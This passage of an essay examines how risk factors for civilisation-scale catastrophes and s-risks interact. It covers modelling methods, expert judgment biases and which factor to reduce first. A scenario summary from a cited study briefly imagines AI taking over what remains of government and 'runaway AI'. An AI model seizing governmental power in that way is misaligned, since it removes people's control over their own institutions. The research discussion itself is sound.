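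A Bayesian network is more flexible. It consists of events joined by arrows, and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The arrows can represent a common cause, such as polarisation that weakens both the police and prevention efforts. Analysts can also update the network as evidence arrives.

Bayesian networks don't entirely avoid the problem of too many combinations, because an event with ten direct causes still needs a table with 1,024 entries. Modellers can greatly reduce this number by adding intermediate steps. If five of the ten factors affect only the quality of government, the other five affect only the strength of weapons, and catastrophe depends only on those two conditions, 68 entries are enough (32 + 32 + 4). But this assumes that none of the ten factors affects the risk in any other way.

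Another shortcut is the "noisy-OR" gate, which needs only one number per cause. Like the disjunctive model of catastrophe, it gives each cause an independent chance of producing the outcome, so the joint effect is always sub-additive. A modeller who used it to save time would unintentionally rule out Baumann's claim.

Getting well-calibrated estimates from experts is also hard, and Jackson and colleagues list this among the main limits of Bayesian networks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tests whether a language model could help. When the researchers gave it results from two benchmarks that measure similar skills, its estimates of how much AI would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Fatigue would not affect a language model filling in 1,024 entries, but its estimates could be consistent and still share the same error.

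The field has no standard method. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that the European Union's code of practice asks AI developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and that experts don't agree on what they are. Some researchers don't use numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts from hazard to harm and recommends different tools for risks that arise through feedback and cascades than for those that follow a linear path. Such flowcharts can show where two risks depend on the same safeguard, but not how much worse the risks are together.

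#### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in the 1960s to correct forecasts that treated future events as unrelated. Experts estimate the probability of each event, then judge how much it would raise or lower the probability of every other event. A computer simulates the events many times in random order and adjusts the remaining probabilities after each event. Four events require 12 judgements about influence and ten require 90, which is far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations of ten events happening or not.

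The method is well suited to estimating how often risk factors coincide, and it can also expose inconsistent answers. In the earlier example, a civil conflict has a 20 per cent chance and raises the chance of a malevolent leader from 10 to 40 per cent, so half of the worlds with such a leader also have a conflict. If an expert accepts those figures but puts the chance of conflict in worlds with such a leader at only 30 per cent, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

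It is less useful for finding out whether a combination does more harm than its parts. The analyst can include the catastrophe as one of the events, but experts judge only how each factor separately affects it, so the analyst needs a rule for combining those effects. Multiplying the odds is a natural choice, but this is the logistic model without interaction terms, which can produce super-linear growth whether or not the experts expect it.

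#### Simulation

A simulation can represent things that the other methods handle badly, such as delays, feedback and limited stocks, but the modeller has to write a rule for everything that happens. In the food-trade model, for example, two shocks interacted only after the modellers added rules for how countries adapt. Those rules were based on thousands of past shortages, whereas a simulation of polarisation, space colonisation and digital minds would have almost nothing comparable to draw on.

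### A model of cascading risks to 2075

One of the few numerical models of several civilisation-scale disasters shows how much such assumptions matter. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and a co-author (2024) asked how many disasters would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction. They started with five scenarios for the next fifty years: a climate cataclysm, a third world war, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, and a technological boom that ends in collapse. They converted these into growth rates for 19 indicators, such as economic output and trade, and projected each to 2075.

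They then combined the stories. In one combination, AI causes a leak from a biology laboratory to spread out of control. In another, a global drought leads to social breakdown, and AI takes over what remains of government. A "monster" scenario includes every disaster from the five stories.

The main result is that the world would recover from even a single severe catastrophe within about 25 years, but might not recover from several in quick succession around mid-century. If the model produced this result, it would strongly support the idea that societies can cope with one problem but not several.

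Undheim and his co-author mostly assume the extra harm from combined disasters in their model. A single disaster usually slows growth, but when disasters combine, they make growth negative and allow only a minimal rebound before 2075. For the monster scenario, they also multiply the damage by 1.1 to 1.3.

Of these assumptions, the change from slower growth to shrinkage matters most. Suppose an economy normally grows by 3 per cent a year, so that it roughly doubles in 25 years. If a disaster halves the growth rate, the economy still grows by 45 per cent over that time. If growth instead falls to −2 per cent a year, the economy shrinks by 40 per cent. Making that decline 1.3 times as fast increases the loss only to 48 per cent, so the multiplier matters much less, even though it looks like the interaction effect.

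The number of disasters needed for severe effects also depends on how strongly the risks are assumed to interact. According to the discussion, severe effects began only with five to seven disasters if two disasters did twice the damage of one, which presumably means no interaction. The abstract says three to five are enough with a modest interaction, and the conclusion says two or more. Undheim and his co-author acknowledge that the results depend partly on how strongly they assumed the risks would cascade, but the conclusion gives its figure without that condition.

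Their measure of recovery is also limited. The projections end in 2075, so a society that needed forty years to recover from a disaster in 2050 would look the same as one that never recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that anyone who measures failure to recover by a certain date should report it as that, not as permanent loss. Undheim and his co-author say that none of their scenarios reaches extinction and that they modelled only economic growth and decline, not deaths. They expect that a fuller model would give worse results, which is possible, but they can't show it with this model. A more useful version would vary the strength of the interaction from zero upwards and report the result at each level.

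### How people judge several factors at once

Most of these methods rely on experts to estimate what happens when several risk factors are present. Dawson, Johnson and Luke (2017) found in *One too many?* that people can give different answers depending on how they are asked.

In one study, 126 British students imagined a hundred members of a running club on their weekly run in a park and estimated how many would get a minor injury. Each student read only one version, either an ordinary run or a run with one, two or three additional risk factors (steep hills, an uneven path and two extra miles). The average estimate was about 11 injuries with zero, one or two additional factors, but 24 with all three.

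In a second experiment, 83 other students saw all four versions. Their estimates rose fairly evenly, from 8 injuries with no factors to 21 with three. The order of the versions made no significant difference.

In a third experiment, 346 American participants each saw one description of a hundred men aged either 25 or 65. The men had between zero and four risk factors for a heart attack, such as smoking and being overweight, and participants estimated how many would have one before the age of 40 or 80 respectively.

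| Number of factors | Runners, one version seen | Runners, all versions seen | Men aged 25 | Men aged 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 17.8 |
| One | 11.0 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 35.1 |
| Two | 10.4 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 40.4 |
| Three | 23.8 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 44.9 |
| Four | – | – | 38.9 | 57.4 |

The only statistically significant increase in people's estimates was from three factors to four for the younger men, and from none to one for the older men. Dawson and colleagues suggest that estimates jump when the number of factors seems high for the potential victims, and that this happens sooner when the victims are more vulnerable. They advise caution about this explanation, and the evidence for it is fairly weak, because a direct test found no significant difference between the two age groups in how estimates rose with the number of factors.

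The same imaginary run could support either side of the argument about Baumann's claim, depending on whether students saw one version or all of them. Three factors added about 13 injuries in both experiments. Among students who saw only one version, a single factor added nothing, so the joint effect was super-additive. Among those who saw every version, a single factor added about 6 injuries, and three times 6 is more than 13, so the joint effect was sub-additive. The first experiment had only about thirty students in each group, and their estimates varied widely, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

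The experiments don't show which pattern is closer to the truth, since nobody knows how many runners would really be injured. Dawson and colleagues put the three factors at different stages of the run so that participants would have little reason to think the factors interacted. The jump at three factors is therefore more likely to reflect a general impression of danger than a theory about how hills and uneven paths interact. The even steps in the second experiment may be no more accurate, because people who see all the versions may raise their estimate a little each time just to be consistent.

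Dawson and colleagues note that heart-disease risk factors typically have a super-additive effect, which participants also seem to have missed. In the third experiment, participants' estimates for the younger men rose by 10 heart attacks with one risk factor and by 33 with four. The estimates were therefore sub-additive, since 33 is less than four times 10.

Anyone who asks experts to fill in a table of 16 combinations should expect similar problems. An expert who sees only the world with all four factors may give a high number because four sounds like a lot. An expert who works through the whole table may produce a smooth progression that hides a real threshold. It would be sensible to assign experts to the two formats at random and see whether their answers differ. Dawson and colleagues suggest asking people to judge each factor separately before the combination, which should encourage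 more careful thought but might also encourage them to add up their separate judgements.

The number of items on the list may influence experts too. Dawson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between two routes through a minefield. One had five mines, each with a 20 per cent chance of exploding, and the other had ten, each with a 10 per cent chance. People preferred the route with five mines, although it gave them a slightly lower chance of crossing safely (33 per cent rather than 35). Research on "support theory" has found that people also judge an event more probable when it is described in more detail. Splitting "lack of efforts" into its three causes could therefore make a world seem more dangerous even though nothing about it had changed.

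The participants in these experiments were students and online workers. Specialists may do better in their own subjects, as a cardiologist might after seeing many patients with three risk factors. But no specialist has seen a civilisation with three risk factors for astronomical suffering, so expertise in politics or technology may not help much in judging how those factors combine.

### Testing a model with only one civilisation

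The main obstacle is still the lack of a set of comparable civilisations, so history so far provides only one observation, for one of the 16 rows in the table.

Even a fairly large set of civilisations might be too small to detect an interaction, and better methods can't make up for such a shortage. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent with neither of two factors, 2 per cent with either one and 4 per cent with both. Together the factors raise the chance by 3 percentage points, which is 1 point more than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher would need about 3,500 civilisations in each of the four groups for the estimate of that excess to be about twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

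Researchers can still test parts of a model. Countries differ in polarisation, law enforcement and trust, and many have faced floods, epidemics and financial crises. If a model assumes that polarisation does more damage where courts are weak, polarisation should worsen the effects of these ordinary disasters more in countries with weak courts. Researchers could fit the model to crises before, say, 2000 and check whether it predicts later ones. Accurate predictions would make the assumption more credible, though less so for a whole civilisation, which can't get outside help as a country can.

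Crisis exercises would allow an experiment. Organisers could randomly assign teams of officials to deal with a simulated epidemic, a simulated cyberattack, both or neither, and count the good decisions each team made. A test for a super-additive effect requires results from all four conditions. Because the exercise would last for hours or days, it could show how divided attention affects decisions but not how decades of polarisation affect a society.

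Forecasting provides another partial check. Experts could estimate the chance that governments will agree on some safety measure within five years if relations between them worsen, and the chance if they do not. Only the forecast for the condition that occurs can be scored. Over many such questions, researchers could find out whether an expert tends to overestimate or underestimate the combined effect of several problems.

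None of these tests estimates the probability of an s-risk itself. Modellers can at least show how much of their result depends on the assumed interaction by running the model with and without it and publishing both results. If a frightening result disappears without the interaction, modellers have learned how strong the interaction would have to be to produce that result, but they still need to find out whether it is that strong.

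## Which risk factor should be reduced first if they interact?

The best risk factor to reduce first depends on how the factors combine and how often they occur together. If they are dangerous mainly in combination, a society can protect itself by removing any one of them, so it may as well start with the easiest. If each factor can cause a catastrophe by itself, removing one leaves the others as dangerous as before.

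### Where the expected risk lies

Baumann worries most about worlds with many risk factors. If we should worry most where expected harm is greatest, this is justified only if those worlds account for most of the expected risk. Their share depends on both how common and how dangerous they are.

Suppose each of his four factors has a 30 per cent chance of being present, independently of the others. In the safeguard model, each absent factor leaves a safeguard that averts catastrophe with probability *a*. The last column of the table assumes no safeguards and no interaction, with a baseline risk of zero and each factor adding the same amount.

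| Factors present | Share of worlds | Share of risk, a = 0.8 | Share of risk, a = 0.3 | Share of risk, factors simply add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1% | 15% | 0% |
| One | 41% | 9% | 36% | 34% |
| Two | 26% | 28% | 33% | 44% |
| Three | 8% | 40% | 14% | 19% |
| Four | 1% | 22% | 2% | 3% |

Worlds with two or more factors account for about 90 per cent of the risk when safeguards are strong and about 49 per cent when they are weak. Even with strong safeguards, three-factor worlds account for more of the risk than four-factor worlds, which are much rarer.

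If the factors simply add, worlds with two or more factors still account for 66 per cent of the risk. That share is larger than in the model with weak safeguards, where even a world with no factors is about a quarter as dangerous as the worst one. Baumann could therefore be right about where most of the risk lies even if risk factors don't interact.

The share held by worlds with two or more factors also depends heavily on how common each factor is. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being present, that share would fall from 90 to 45 per cent, even with strong safeguards. The share would be larger if catastrophes were also worse in those worlds. With weak safeguards, it would rise from 49 to 76 per cent if each factor doubled the suffering in a catastrophe.

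In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann suggests modelling future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how far people cooperate and what they value. This gives a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount of suffering follows a bell curve. The share of expected suffering that comes from the worst outcomes depends on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm.

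He offers several possible tests of whether the worst outcomes dominate. One requires a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes, of at least 0.75. Another requires the worst 1 per cent of outcomes to contain more than half of expected suffering. If σ is 2, the Gini coefficient is 0.84, which passes the first test, but the second fails because the worst 1 per cent of outcomes contain only about 37 per cent of expected suffering.

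That is about as concentrated as American wealth in 2007, when the richest 1 per cent owned 35 per cent, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. The essay adds that the worst 1 per cent of outcomes could be very varied. In one large collection of American English, 135 words account for half of the text, but 135 different sources of suffering would be a lot to prevent. Baumann's list of risk factors is short, but 11 of its 16 combinations contain at least two factors, so "worlds with several factors" isn't a narrow target either.

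### Factors that tend to occur together

The table assumes the factors are independent. If they share causes, more of the risk lies in the worst worlds, even without any interaction.

Suppose a quarter of worlds are fragile, perhaps because of a long economic depression, and each factor has a 75 per cent chance of being present in a fragile world and a 15 per cent chance in any other. Each factor is still present 30 per cent of the time overall. If the factors simply add, the total risk is the same as before, but the share from worlds with all four factors rises from 3 to 26 per cent.

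With strong safeguards, the total risk also rises when the factors share this cause. If the chance of catastrophe in the worst world is 40 per cent, the overall risk is 1.5 per cent when the factors are independent and 4.4 per cent when they share the cause. Four-factor worlds account for 72 per cent of that 4.4 per cent. Assessors could easily miss this because, as Wiener (2020) points out, they tend to study one hazard at a time, while real communities face many at once.

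A shared cause is also a possible target. Making the fragile worlds like the others would cut the overall risk from 4.4 to 0.4 per cent, while removing one factor from every world would cut it to 1.2 per cent. Targeting the shared cause is modestly better if the two are equally difficult, but a depression may be much harder to prevent than, say, weak law enforcement.

### What removing one factor achieves

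The next table shows how many percentage points the risk falls when one factor is removed. The first column of results uses the safeguard model with *a* at 0.8 and a 40 per cent risk in the worst world. The other two columns assume that each factor has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself.

| Factors present beforehand | Safeguard model | Each factor causes a catastrophe 12% of the time | Each factor causes a catastrophe 80% of the time |
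|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | 8.2 | 0.64 |
| Three | 6.4 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Two | 1.3 | 10.6 | 16 |
| One | 0.26 | 12 | 80 |

In the safeguard model, removing one of four factors reduces the risk by 125 times as much as removing the only factor present. Removing any of the four has the same effect, because each removal restores an equally strong safeguard. The choice should therefore depend on cost and tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort makes. Removing a second factor reduces the risk by only a fifth as much as removing the first, so campaigns against different factors partly duplicate one another.

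In the last column, removing one of four factors barely reduces the risk, because the other three will almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway. Each removal reduces the risk by more than the one before, so a programme that removes two factors and then runs out of money achieves very little.

In the middle column, any one factor can cause a catastrophe by itself, and the worst world has the same 40 per cent risk as in the safeguard model. Removing one of the four factors still cuts that risk by 8 points. Removing a single factor is futile only if the remaining ones are close to certain to cause disaster. When each factor has only a small chance of doing so, one can treat them almost as separate problems.

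Real dangers probably mix these structures. In the earlier fault tree, an s-risk required advanced technology and either a cruel ruler or a profitable industry that causes suffering, and the total risk was 8.4 per cent. Removing the ruler would cut the risk to 6 per cent, and removing the industry would cut it to 3 per cent. Removing the technology would cut it to zero, because both routes to the s-risk require it. But technology is also probably the hardest factor to remove, and its benefits would be lost too. A factor's place in the structure determines how much removing it would help, but that still has to be weighed against the difficulty of removing it.

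### One broad safeguard

Baumann's 2019 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a reason to increase prevention efforts first. He thinks most s-risks are avoidable given enough will. If so, they are far more likely in worlds without adequate efforts to avert them, and lack of effort looks like the main obstacle. Even a society with good courts and moderate politics may do nothing about a danger that nobody has pointed out.

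However, other factors can make prevention useless, as when hostile factions dismiss it. Suppose a polarised society that makes no effort to prevent catastrophe faces a 40 per cent risk. Serious efforts would avert 95 per cent of catastrophes in a united society but only 20 per cent in a polarised one, and ending polarisation would halve the risk even without those efforts. Prevention efforts alone would then cut the risk to 32 per cent, ending polarisation alone would cut it to 20 per cent, and doing both would cut it to 1 per cent. Polarisation is the better place to start in this society, even though prevention would then reduce the remaining risk by a larger proportion.

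Others favour better governance in general. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation able to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage would also handle any extinction threat better, because it would have more resources, more foresight and a greater ability to coordinate. Improving governance in this way is attractive if nobody knows which threat will come.

The review *No Place to Hide?* partly supports this view. It examined which places would best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. Good governance was among the factors that helped most often, along with isolation, self-sufficiency and decentralisation. But no place was resilient against everything, and the factors often conflicted. Even Australia, which did best, would need trade and international cooperation. A safeguard that helps against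 many dangers may therefore weaken protection against others.

Broad measures can also have unintended effects. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* contrasts them with targeted measures, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict. Targeted measures change fewer things, so they have fewer ways to backfire, but broad measures, such as promoting stable institutions that encourage compromise, could improve a wider range of futures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether additional resources do more good when spent on specific dangers, groups of dangers or underlying risk factors.

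### The cheapest factor

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule for choosing between layers of protection against a single danger is to improve the layer whose chance of failure can be halved the most times, since each halving also halves the risk. The same rule applies to safeguards in the safeguard model. It often favours improving a layer that already works fairly well, because reducing a failure rate from nearly 100 per cent to 50 may be much harder than reducing it from 10 to 5.

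Using the rule requires knowing how hard each improvement would be. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2015) planned to compare ways to reduce global risks by estimating first how likely and severe the risks are and how they interact, then how much each intervention would reduce them and at what cost, and finally what others are already doing. The last step matters here because a cheap and popular cause, such as better policing, may get enough money without help from people worried about s-risks. The institute had no results at the time.

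Ord argues that if several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is most tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their contribution to total risk. He calls this the "Principle of Proportionality." *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord makes hardly any effort to estimate tractability, though he admits it is crucial.

The principle also works poorly when factors interact. With four independent factors and strong safeguards, removing any one from every world would cut the overall risk by about 55 per cent, so the four contributions add up to 218 per cent. One could still give each factor a quarter of the budget, but the overlap between their contributions suggests that the second quarter will achieve less than the first.

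### Spreading the effort

Because risk factors probably compound one another, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* recommends keeping many of them at fairly safe levels instead of trying to eliminate any one, much as people look after their health by avoiding several kinds of extremes.

The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from compounding alone. In the earlier example, four independent factors with strong safeguards gave an overall risk of 1.5 per cent. Suppose a budget could either reduce one factor's probability from 30 per cent to zero or reduce two factors' probabilities from 30 to 15 per cent each. Concentrating the budget would cut the overall risk to 0.68 per cent, while splitting it would cut the risk only to 0.79 per cent, because a fixed reduction in a factor's probability lowers the overall risk by a larger proportion when that probability is already lower.

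Diminishing returns can reverse this. If each half of the budget halves the probability of whichever factor it goes to, spending both halves on one factor gives an overall risk of 0.89 per cent, while splitting them gives 0.79 per cent. In practice, the first improvements are usually the cheapest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore argue for strengthening all three of their layers, but only when the budget is fairly large, because a small one may run out while the layer that was best to fund first is still the best to fund.

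Risk factors could also compound through a threshold. Suppose a society copes with any single factor but fails when two or more are present, and the chance of that is initially 35 per cent. Eliminating one factor cuts the chance to 22 per cent, and so does reducing the probability of each of the four factors by a quarter, so the choice would depend only on which was cheaper.

Uncertainty also favours a broad strategy. The Center for Reducing Suffering compares a narrow strategy to trying to draw the longest of a hundred tickets by speculation. The worst source of future suffering may be one that researchers currently neglect or haven't thought of. The Center therefore favours giving considerable weight to broad research and to building a larger movement, which could help with many dangers and correct mistaken priorities. It claims to show only that a broad strategy could reduce more suffering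 than a narrow one, even if the worst outcomes contain most of the suffering.

### Acting in the worst worlds

One could also prepare specifically for worlds where many factors coincide, because each success there would be worth so much. These preparations have to work when little else does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the mundane example of not using computers to store the plans for a power cut. For s-risks, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* suggests technical measures that would discourage extremely harmful behaviour by AI systems even during an escalating conflict. Such measures are appealing because, once installed, they may not depend on goodwill between the parties.

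The main objection, which Baumann raises in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, is that some futures may contain a great deal of suffering because suffering is hard to prevent in them. He thinks there is as much reason to focus on tractable futures as on very bad ones, and recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

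In the safeguard model, this objection can change the answer. In the independent case, with strong safeguards, removing a factor from every three-factor world would cut the overall risk by 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for two-factor worlds, 0.26 for four-factor worlds and 0.11 for one-factor worlds. But if an attempt to remove a factor always succeeds when only one is present, and each additional factor halves its chance of success, two-factor worlds become the best target, with an expected reduction of 0.17 points, and four-factor worlds become the worst, with 0.03.

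Nobody knows whether the chance of success falls that fast. DiGiovanni thinks avoiding the worst cases might be easier than fully aligning AI with human intentions or ensuring an excellent future. But in a world with all four of Baumann's factors, almost nobody is trying to prevent s-risks, and the few who are must deal with hostile factions and weak courts.

The objection applies most strongly to plans that rely on people in those worlds. DiGiovanni describes two ways to influence the distant future. One is to prevent the world from getting locked into a state that leads to massive suffering, and the other is to make later generations better able to respond to dangers they will understand better than we do. Preparing later generations could work well in a decent society that faces an unfamiliar threat, but it would fail if those generations didn't care. Preventing lock-in relies on people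 acting now, while they still have some influence over which factors will be present.
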